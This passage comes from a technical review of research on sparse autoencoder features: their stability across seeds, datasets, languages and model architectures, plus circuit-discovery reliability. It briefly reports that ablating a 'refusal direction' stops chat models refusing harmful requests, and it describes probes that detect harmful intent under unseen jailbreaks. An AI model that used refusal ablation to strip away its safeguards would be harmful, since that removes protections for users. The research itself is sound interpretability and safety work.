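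Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report a method with no such cost. They start from the fact that ordinary training lets a latent's encoder and decoder directions drift apart. Suppose an activation is $s$ times the decoder direction $d$, and only this latent is active. Ignoring the offsets, the encoder direction $w$ produces the value $s(w \cdot d)$, and the decoder returns $s(w \cdot d)\,d$. This equals the original activation only if $w \cdot d = 1$. The method enforces this for every latent by calculating the encoder direction from a freely trained vector $a$:

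$$w = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$$

For example, if $d$ is (1, 0) and $a$ is (0.2, 0.5), then $a \cdot d$ is 0.2, so the formula adds 0.8 times $d$ and $w$ becomes (1, 0.5).

On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the constraint improved reconstruction at most levels of sparsity and reduced the share of dead latents to nearly zero, from about 20% in small ordinary L1 dictionaries. A stricter rule that makes the encoder and decoder directions identical also reduced dead latents, but worsened reconstruction. On Gemma 2 2B, aligned dictionaries with 65,000 latents were more similar across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training, and the gap widened over time.

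Brzozowski and Chung attribute the closer agreement to the constraint removing a freedom to rotate. The constraint can't remove the kind of rotation in the time-of-day example, because turning a latent's encoder and decoder directions together leaves $w \cdot d$ unchanged. Some of the gain may come from having fewer dead latents, which would have no counterpart in the other dictionary, and some from faster training. Most of the runs used 50 million tokens, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability in GPT-2 dictionaries falls early in training and then levels off. A comparison after several billion tokens would show whether aligned dictionaries end up with fewer unstable features or only reach the same level sooner.

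## Do features keep their meaning when the data change?

The seed experiments kept the text fixed, but researchers often take a dictionary that someone else trained on web pages and use it to study a chatbot, or rely on a published label for a latent when they analyse a different kind of text. This raises the questions of whether a dictionary trained on different text would have learned different features, and whether a latent that tracks a concept in one kind of text also tracks it in another.

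### Dictionaries trained on other text

In the forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same layer of the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 latents, the same settings and 400 million training tokens. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each dictionary explained about 81% of the variance in activations on its own kind of text and 74% to 75% on the other kind.

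The dictionaries differed much more on the specific concept of refusal. Earlier work had identified a "refusal direction" in chat models, which is the average difference between activations after harmful and harmless instructions. Removing it makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. The web dictionary needed more than 32 latents to approximate this direction better than the chat dictionary's best single latent did. Removing that latent's direction suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest latent in the web dictionary seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb".

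Kissane and colleagues think the cause is that harmful requests are rare in web text. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training is unlikely to assign one to something so rare. They also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version before chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. However, they trained only one dictionary for each combination. Dictionaries also differ between seeds, as Paulo and Belrose found, so repeated runs would show how much of the gap is due to the text.

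*Domain specific SAEs*, another forum post, compares ways of adapting a dictionary for Gemma 2B to a narrow subject. One type of adapted dictionary produced features that were rarer in web text and less similar to those in the general dictionary. Human raters who did not know which dictionary a feature came from also rated these features higher in quality.

The training text can also affect how similar dictionaries trained from different seeds are. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that these dictionaries differ partly because the text is unfamiliar to the model. They had each model generate text from only a start-of-text marker, then trained two TopK dictionaries on that text from different seeds. The table compares the share of latents that matched one to one, at the usual threshold of 0.7, with the share for dictionaries trained on other text.

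| Model | Model's own text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71.5% | Three instruction datasets: 61.1% to 71.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.1% | Three instruction datasets: 12.8% to 22.3% |
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | Two web datasets: 54.1% and 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | Two web datasets: 57.8% and 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | Two web datasets: 38.9% and 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | Two web datasets: 22.2% and 22.5% |
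| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | Two web datasets: 10.7% and 9.4% |

The model's own text gave better agreement than collections of instructions and answers, but the Pythia models had not learned to follow instructions. For the smaller Pythia model, the advantage over two of the three collections was negligible. The model's own text did worse than web text in nine of ten cases. Cho and colleagues suggest that the generated text had too little variety. In Gemma's text, for example, only 0.4% of the vocabulary appeared as the first token. These results support avoiding text that is foreign to the model, but not replacing web text with generated text. With only two seeds per condition, the smallest differences may be noise.

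Agreement between seeds also predicts usefulness poorly here. When Cho and colleagues used the dictionaries to classify text, those trained on the model's own text did better in 12 of 18 comparisons.

### Why a label can fit the top examples and fail elsewhere

Labels based on the most strongly activating texts can mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this with single neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

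Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Random directions in BERT's activations produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own.

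Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT's activations are arranged. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar.

Even when a latent does respond to the concept in its label, it may be inactive on many passages that contain the concept. Its top examples won't reveal this, because they include only passages on which it is strongly active. Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages about Olympic athletes, 9,900 in English and 100 in Serbian, and a latent is active on 95% of the English ones and half of the Serbian ones. Its top 20 examples will probably all be in English, so the label "Olympic athletes" will look right. The latent misses 545 of the 10,000 passages, or about 5%, and only a separate test on the Serbian passages would reveal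 that it misses half of them.

### Recognising unanswerable questions

Abstract concepts are a harder test because they can appear in very different forms from one text to another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether latents can distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They used five datasets, including two they built themselves (equations and celebrities).

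| Dataset | Answerable | Unanswerable | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage contains the answer | The passage lacks the answer | 1,800 |
| IDK | "Singapore has reported 16 deaths." Where are the deaths? | A passage mentions an arrest but no place. Where was the arrest? | 484 |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question with its own passage | A yes-or-no question with the passage from a similar example | 2,000 |
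| Equations | $n$ and $v$ are given. What is $n/v$? | $n$ and $u$ are given. What is $n \times t$? | 2,000 |
| Celebrities | How old is Gerard Butler? | How old is Tania Scott (an invented name)? | 600 |

Heindrich and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, with public dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31. They took 2,000 SQuAD questions, half of them answerable, and looked for the latents whose value at the last token best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. For comparison, they used the same questions to train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn a weight for each number in the raw activation. They then applied both to the other four datasets without refitting.

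On SQuAD, the best latents at layer 31 had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probes about 0.9. Neither was reliable on other datasets. Several latents and the probe did well on the equations, and a few latents matched the probe on IDK, but the latents did badly on BoolQ. On the celebrity questions, some latents did well and the probe did badly. According to the conference abstract, the latents' performance ranged from almost random to better than the probes. Results were generally worse at layer 20, and choosing the latents on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make transfer much worse.

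Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent. The latents and the probe both kept their accuracy when Heindrich and colleagues slightly reworded the SQuAD instructions in five ways.

When Heindrich and colleagues repeated the search on each dataset, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy every time. But at layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were not the ones the SQuAD search had selected. The researchers conclude that the dictionary contains good features for answerability and that the standard search fails to find them.

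This conclusion depends on the separate latents all tracking answerability. A latent that responds to famous names would solve the celebrity task, and one that responds to undefined letters would solve the equations, but neither would represent answerability in general. A single latent that did well on all five datasets would be stronger evidence, provided the researchers had picked it without looking at the test results. The main scores use each latent's value before the JumpReLU threshold. After the threshold, many latents are inactive and the search finds fewer useful ones.

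### Other languages and another alphabet

Translation changes the form of a text while keeping most of its meaning. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary that detects the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same prompts, the AUC was 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was less active in all of them than in English, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

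A classifier that uses many latents can be less fragile. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) summed each latent's activations over all tokens in a text and recorded whether the total exceeded 1. They then trained a classifier on these binary values. They used existing dictionaries for Gemma 2, and their tasks included detecting harmful prompts and toxic comments. F1 scores exceeded 0.8, and F1 is high only if the classifier catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms.

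A toxicity classifier trained on English and applied unchanged to other languages scored 15% to 20% lower than one trained on the target language. Both classifiers used the same dictionary, so its latents carry information about toxicity in the other languages. But the classifier has to weight them differently, so a set of latents that identifies toxicity in English does not reliably identify it in other languages.

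Gallifant and colleagues also report that latents scored higher than probes on activations, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues found that latents seldom beat them. One possible reason is that Gallifant and colleagues gave the latents information from every token but gave the probe only the last one. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, latents limited to the last token beat the probes on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the latents could use all tokens, and fell to 8.7% when the probes could too.

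Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian to separate the effect of script from that of language. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss, so a researcher can change the script while keeping every word. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses the same approach. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, had native speakers check paraphrases of them, and recorded which latents were active at the last token in Gemma 3 27B.

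English sentences and their Russian paraphrases share no wording or script, but their sets of active latents had an average Jaccard index of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. When only the script of a Serbian sentence changed, the index was 0.73. Many latents therefore respond to something close to meaning.

Karne then tested individual labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists latents with automatically generated descriptions. For each sentence, Karne picked latents that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and had labels describing content, such as "political leaders". If such a label is right, the latent should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often the latents were inactive on those versions.

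| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. This ratio is an upper bound, because Karne chose latents that were already active on the English and Russian versions. This selection favored neither Serbian script, so the comparison between Cyrillic and Latin is fairer. The latents failed to activate on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin at layer 53 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), but there was no clear difference at layer 16.

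The problem seems to be in the latents rather than in how the labels were written. Labels from two language models gave nearly the same ratios, and so did the full set of latents, including those whose labels did not describe content. Karne notes that the miss rates follow the likely amount of training text in each language, judging by shares of web pages, which are 40% to 45% for English, 6% to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. This is only a correlation across a few languages. A missed latent also doesn't mean the model missed the meaning, because a related latent may have been active instead.

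### Is the dictionary or the model at fault?

A latent can fail on new text because the dictionary describes the activations badly, or because the model represents the concept differently there. Probes help distinguish these explanations because they read the same activations without using the dictionary. If a probe trained on the old text works on the new text, the model represents the concept in a way that transfers, and the latent has failed to capture it. If the probe also fails, the cause remains unclear, because the probe may have learned a shortcut from its training data.

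The clearest evidence against the dictionaries comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who in 2025 tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. The new test set contained prompts from other sources, jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) that the classifiers had not seen, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt. A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the original kind of data and 0.999 on the new set. The best single latents did worse on both. Classifiers using about 20 latents did almost perfectly on the original kind but distinctly worse on the new set.

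Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation. Its AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the new set. The reconstruction contains everything the latents capture about an activation, so the dictionary must have discarded some information that the probe needed on new data. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap between single latents and the probe, which fits Kissane and colleagues' finding that the training text matters.

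The probe's near-perfect score is partly due to the dictionary. Smith and colleagues used its latents to discover that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other accidental differences before training the probe. They also point out that harmful intent may not be a single concept for the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it. That could explain why single latents did badly, but not why the reconstruction lost information.

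Another possible explanation is that classifiers built on latents rely on irrelevant ones that happen to fit the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks. For each task, they had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. For two of the tasks, this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. In the "living room" task, the problem was the most relevant latent, which did not respond to French.

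The cause of the answerability results is harder to identify. On the celebrity questions, some latents succeeded where the probe failed, so the activations contained usable information that the probe had missed. Heindrich and colleagues also trained ten probes on different samples of SQuAD questions. The probes pointed in similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely.

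In other cases the model's own representation changes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines directions that correlate with properties such as factuality. The model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This mainly affects information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic facts mostly stays the same. Pushing activations along such a direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A better dictionary would not solve this problem, because a latent could detect the same direction perfectly throughout while its label stopped being true.

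The model may still represent a concept even when a latent and a probe both fail. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests new combinations of known concepts, for example by training on concepts 1 and 2 together and on 2 and 3 together, then testing on 1 and 3. When there are more concepts than dimensions, a linear probe can fail on the new pair. A dictionary, whose encoder applies the same fixed calculation to every activation, can fail too. Sparse coding runs a separate search for each activation to find a small set of directions that rebuilds it, and it recovered the concepts where the probe and dictionary failed.

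Nobody has yet separated the two explanations for the Serbian results. A researcher could train a probe to recognise a topic in English and Russian sentences, then apply it unchanged to both Serbian scripts. If the probe did equally well on both while the latents still missed Cyrillic more often, the dictionary would be the likely cause.

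## Do separately trained models learn the same features?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which says that neural networks trained on similar tasks converge on similar features and circuits. If it holds, an explanation of one model applies at least partly to others, and researchers don't have to start again with every model. The hypothesis is hard to test with dictionaries, because even two dictionaries for the same model differ in many of their features.

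### Strong and weak universality

The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature in one model has a counterpart in the others that responds to the same inputs and plays the same role. A weaker form is only that some features recur. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues suggest another weaker form, in which two models' features may differ individually but be arranged similarly, so that a rotation or a similar transformation would map one arrangement onto the other. They cite earlier findings that features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. As in the time-of-day example, two models can share such a circle even if their dictionaries divide it differently.

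Early tests compared neurons. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues correlated neuron activity across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that some neurons recur. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and some architectures have no close equivalent of an MLP neuron, so later studies mostly compare dictionary latents.

### Matching individual features across architectures

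Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. (This is a different team from the one that found the indirect object circuit.) Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries information along the text in a running state. Both models learned from the Pile and use the same tokenizer. The researchers trained a dictionary with 24,576 latents and an L1 penalty after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They then ran a million tokens through both models and gave each Pythia latent the score

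$$\rho_i = \max_j \, \mathrm{corr}(v_i, u_j)$$

Here $v_i$ lists the activations of Pythia latent $i$ on all the tokens, and $u_j$ lists the activations of Mamba latent $j$, which can come from any layer. For comparison, they repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained with a different seed, with a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia, and with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity.

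| What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Dictionary seed | 0.806 |
| Model seed | 0.725 |
| Architecture (Mamba) | 0.681 |
| Random dictionary | Below 0.196 in at least 99% of cases |

Training a new dictionary on the same model lowered the average best correlation between features from 1 to 0.806. Comparing Pythia with Mamba, which has a different architecture, lowered it to 0.681, so roughly three fifths of the total drop appeared with a new dictionary alone. For more than 60% of Pythia's latents, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the second Pythia model. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth. For example, features in layer 4 of Pythia most often matched features around layer 8 of Mamba. Neurons matched much less closely, with an average best correlation of 0.291, compared with 0.078 for a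 random baseline.

These matches are evidence about individual features, not just overall geometry. They don't establish a one-to-one correspondence, because several Pythia latents can have the same best match in Mamba. The random dictionary controls for the likelihood that the best of nearly 590,000 candidates will match well by chance, but not for regularities in the text. Any two latents that respond to the word "in" will correlate, and Heap and colleagues found many single-word latents even in networks with random weights. A dictionary trained on a Mamba with random weights would be a harder baseline and would show how many matches depend on what the models learned.

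The L1 penalty probably helped too, since L1 dictionaries agreed across seeds more than TopK dictionaries did in most of the comparisons described earlier. Wang and colleagues report that further tests with TopK dictionaries, other datasets and models with 2.8 billion weights also support their conclusion.

### Similar geometry

Lan and colleagues asked whether features that match by activation also have similar positions relative to one another. They paired each latent with the most strongly correlated latent in another model that uses the same tokenizer. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs that shared a latent with another pair. This left 10% to 30% of the pairs, typically 20%.

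They compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards minor directions, then finds combinations of dimensions in one space that correlate with combinations in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether features that are far apart in one dictionary have partners that are far apart in the other. Neither score changes if one space is rotated. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs at random.

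For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. SVCCA allows for stretching and skewing as well as rotation, so the arrangements of features in the two models seem to correspond loosely, without preserving distances well.

A high score for the whole space could arise just because related features sit together in both models. Even if every month were paired with the wrong month, the months as a group would still line up. Lan and colleagues partly address this problem by shuffling pairs within a single subject. For 126 calendar features in two Pythia models, the correct pairs scored 0.65 and the shuffled pairs 0.07. But for 21 country features in two generations of Gemma, the scores were 0.39 and 0.17, and the difference was not statistically significant.

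These results describe the geometry among selected features and don't measure what share of all features is universal. The share of pairs that passed the filters fell to 2–4% when Lan and colleagues used their own dictionaries, which they had trained on far less text than the public ones. A set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03, so good individual matches do not guarantee similar geometry.

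Two 2026 papers support the geometric claim in other settings. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) studies language models trained separately on different languages. Searching for the nearest activation in the other model found a sentence's counterpart 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after a single fitted rotation. More flexible mappings had a lower squared error but found fewer correct counterparts, perhaps because a rotation preserves every angle. This shows that whole sentences have similar positions in the two models, but the models could still build those positions from different features.

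*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares which inputs lie close together in different models. These neighbours usually overlapped more when measured on sparse dictionary features than on raw embeddings, especially between models for different kinds of data, though they sometimes overlapped less between image models. A dictionary may remove some of the models' differences, but the paper does not match features one to one between models.

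### A rotation between retrained models

If two models differ mainly by a rotation, a dictionary trained on one should work on the other after that rotation is applied. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. McCann trained a dictionary on the first model's activations and applied it unchanged to the others. At most layers, explained variance was negative, meaning the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then used the Procrustes method to fit a rotation for each pair of models and applied the same dictionary to the rotated activations.

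The table shows the range of average correlations across the places McCann tested in the residual stream. Each correlation compares a latent's activations on the first model with its activations on another model, for the same text.

| First model's dictionary applied to the others | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of each latent | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
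| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

Reconstruction recovers almost completely, but individual features recover only partly. A correlation of 0.44 means that a latent's activity in one model accounts for about a fifth of the variation in its activity in the other. McCann concludes that features are universal up to a rotation and attributes the remaining gap to a small effect that a rotation can't capture. But the correlations suggest the gap is large, at least for the features in these dictionaries.

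The two measures can differ so much because the dictionary can reconstruct the rotated activations well while using different latents from those it would use for the same word in the first model. In McCann's control on a small model trained on sequences of brackets, the dictionary reached an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 on rotated activations from other seeds. A rotation that matched only the mean and covariance of the two sets of activations could therefore restore most of the reconstruction, even if few features corresponded.

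The coordinates also change during training. When McCann applied a dictionary from one checkpoint of a Pythia run to another (steps 3,000 and 143,000), explained variance was −0.86, and a fitted rotation raised it to 0.73. So a dictionary can stop working on the model it was made for if training continues. This result comes from one layer of one model, and McCann calls it the most doubtful part of the work.

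### Is the rotation random?

McCann also argues that the rotation is completely random, as if each training run had picked its coordinates by chance. The distance between a rotation $R$ and no rotation at all, $I$, is

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)}$$

In $d$ dimensions, a random rotation has a trace close to 0, so its Frobenius distance from the identity should be about $\sqrt{2d}$. For Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions, this gives 32.00, and McCann measured an average of 31.99 for the fitted rotations. Their eigenvalues were also spread around the unit circle like those of random rotations.

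Neither test can prove that a matrix is random. A matrix that moves each of the 512 coordinates along by one place, with the last becoming the first, also has a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann rules out this case by showing that the fitted rotations are not close to any reordering of the coordinates. A slight tendency for certain coordinates to correspond would be much harder to detect this way.

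de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found such a tendency. They compared Pythia-160M with other language models, including a second Pythia-160M from another seed, on 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model they found the most correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. The average was 0.27 with the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs. For the two Pythia seeds, the correlation with the original coordinates was 0.30, and rotation lowered it by a similar amount.

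One possible reason is that the standard training algorithm, Adam, adjusts each coordinate separately and so treats the original axes differently from other directions. A dictionary still can't transfer between models without alignment, but the rotation between them is not completely random.

### Decoder directions that match too well

McCann found, puzzlingly, that before any alignment, the closest decoder directions in dictionaries for different Pythia seeds had an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, and at least 99% of features at intermediate layers had a match above 0.5. McCann attributes this to the decoders matching while the encoders use a rotated set of coordinates.

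That is hard to accept, because a dictionary's encoder and decoder work in the same coordinates. If the second model's features are a randomly rotated copy of the first model's, its decoder directions should be rotated too. McCann's dictionaries have 4,096 latents in a 512-dimensional space, and the closest of that many random directions has a similarity of only about 0.16 to a given direction.

The similarity is higher than the 0.89 mentioned earlier for ordinary dictionaries that shared a starting point and were trained on the same model, Pythia-160M. Dictionaries for different models should not agree more closely than dictionaries for the same model.

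The most likely explanation is that McCann's dictionaries all started from the same random directions and stayed close to them. McCann doesn't say how they were initialised, but they were trained on only 65,536 tokens, compared with 8 billion in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment. McCann has released the code, so another researcher could test this by giving each dictionary its own seed and repeating the comparison. If the match dropped to about 0.16, the decoder agreement would be an artefact of the shared starting point, and the random rotation account would still hold. If the match stayed near 0.9, that account would need revising.

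*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) has a similar pattern. It compares language models before and after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. Dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features. With seed 0 as the reference, dictionaries for the original and lightly pruned models matched on 50% to 80%. The paper treats this large gap as evidence that its comparisons measure real effects of pruning. But if both dictionaries started from seed 0, the shared seed may explain much of the match. Some real agreement is plausible because pruning leaves the model's coordinates in place. Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds on the two models would show how much.

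Either way, McCann advises researchers to check a dictionary's reconstruction on another model as well as its decoder directions, because similar directions alone don't show that the dictionary works there. But the evidence for the rotation comes from one independent researcher working with small models, and in *Features of SAEs are universal* McCann specifically asks others to scrutinise the randomness claim.

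### Does steering transfer?

A feature that carries over to another model should also have the same effect there. McCann tested this with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann built three for the first Pythia seed, one each for sentiment, the size of numbers, and names in sentences like those in the indirect object task. Each vector was the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of 20 sentences. McCann then added the vectors unchanged to the other seeds' activations.

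At every strength tested, the vectors changed the other models' output probabilities more than the first model's, by a factor of 1.8 to 10. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, and the forum post describes the vectors as pushing the other models in the opposite direction. The measurement can't show a reversal, because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and measures how far the output probabilities move, not whether a sentence became more positive or more negative. A random rotation wouldn't predict a reversal either, since it would leave the old vector almost perpendicular to the right one, with a typical similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative. The vectors may have disrupted the other models by pushing their activations outside their usual range.

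The bracket models gave more varied results. McCann trained four of them with input and output weights copied from the first model and frozen. A vector for the depth of nested brackets worked about as well in these four as in the first. A second vector, which suppressed the detection of invalid sequences, needed about four times the strength in the four models. A third, for closing brackets, had no effect in the first model at low strength but reduced accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points. McCann suggests that shared output weights keep some directions the same across models, which fits the success of the depth vector.

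The obvious remedy is to rotate a steering vector before using it in another model. The paper's abstract describes this as working, but the experiments used only unrotated vectors, and the forum post lists the improvement as a prediction. Testing that prediction would be more informative than another reconstruction score, especially if the test measured whether the target behaviour changed in the intended direction.

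### Training one dictionary on several models

Researchers can train a single dictionary on several models at once instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did this for vision models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. Their dictionary takes activations from any one model and reconstructs those of the others. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, four language models from different families with about a billion weights each.

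Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the models don't need the same coordinates or even the same number of dimensions. What they share is the numbering of the latents. The models divide text into tokens differently, so Ognev and colleagues first cut the text into stretches that every model can represent exactly. For each stretch, let $a_m$ be the list of latent values from model $m$'s encoder. The method chooses the active latents for all the models together:

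$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

Dividing by the length of each list keeps the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice. Each decoder must then rebuild its own model's activations, both from that model's latent values and from those of the other models.

This procedure builds in much of what the universality hypothesis claims. It uses one list of latents for every model and makes the same latents active in all of them. *SPARC* (2025), an earlier method of the same kind, states that its selection rule "structurally enforces shared activation patterns". The crosscoder, a related design that represents two models with one set of latents, can have a different bias. In the variant that *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes, some latents are designated as shared from the start and have the same decoder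 direction in both models. The training loss penalizes the use of these latents only 10% to 20% as much as the use of latents that belong to one model, so a count of shared features will partly reflect the lower penalty.

A fairer test is to select the latents using each model's activations separately. To prepare their dictionary for this, Ognev and colleagues used only one randomly chosen model's activations to select the latents in half of the training steps. The table gives the average explained variance for the four models.

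| Dictionary | Joint selection | One model alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 |
| A separate dictionary for each model | – | 0.831 |

With SPARC, the figure for Gemma fell from 0.631 under joint selection to 0.251 when Gemma's activations alone selected the latents, so joint selection had hidden how poorly the dictionary fitted Gemma. SPARC's latents correlated more strongly across models than SharedSAE's under joint selection, but less strongly when each model's activations selected the latents alone. SharedSAE's correlations were 1.8 times as high as those of separate dictionaries matched after training.

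This is better evidence than agreement under joint selection, but the training still pushes the encoders towards agreement. An encoder for Llama can learn to detect whatever tends to accompany a given latent in Gemma, even if a dictionary trained on Llama alone would divide the same information differently. Still, the results show that the models hold much of the same information in a form that a simple encoder can read. Latent values computed from one model explained about 75% of the variance in another model's activations on average, although all four models had influenced which latents were active.

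Training a joint dictionary on one normal model and one with random weights would help show how much sharing the method produces by itself. A joint dictionary can be useful even without strong universality. Ognev and colleagues added a new model by training only its encoder and decoder, leaving the shared latents and their descriptions unchanged. The extended dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as a separate dictionary. An auditor could reuse existing labels this way, but would still have to check them on the new model's own activations.

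## Does the circuit found depend on the prompts and settings used to find it?

Two searches for the same task in the same model can return different connections if researchers change the prompts or settings. Méloux and colleagues argue that a circuit is an estimate made from a sample of prompts, and that researchers should report its uncertainty as they would for any other estimate.

### How scores become a circuit

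An automatic search usually has three steps. Researchers score every connection on every prompt, average each connection's scores, and keep the connections with the largest averages. The score is the activation-patching score $S$ defined earlier, with a connection as the component $e$. For $n$ prompts, the average is

$$\hat{S}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x_{\mathrm{corr},i})$$

This estimates the connection's mean effect over all prompts of that kind, which nobody can measure directly. The last step turns the averages into a yes-or-no decision for each connection, and a small change in the scores can have a large effect at this step. The table shows invented scores for five connections on four prompts. The last column gives the averages after replacing prompt 1 with a second copy of prompt 2.

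| Connection | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Average of 2, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9.00 | 8.50 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.25 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.75 | 3.50 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.50 | 3.00 |

If the researchers keep three connections, the original circuit is A, B and C, and the new one is A, B and D. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of only 0.5, even though no average moved by more than one point. If the researchers had kept two connections, they would have found A and B both times, because both score well above the rest. Stability therefore depends on how noisy the scores are and how many lie close to the cut-off. In GPT-2 small, there are 32,491 connections to choose from.

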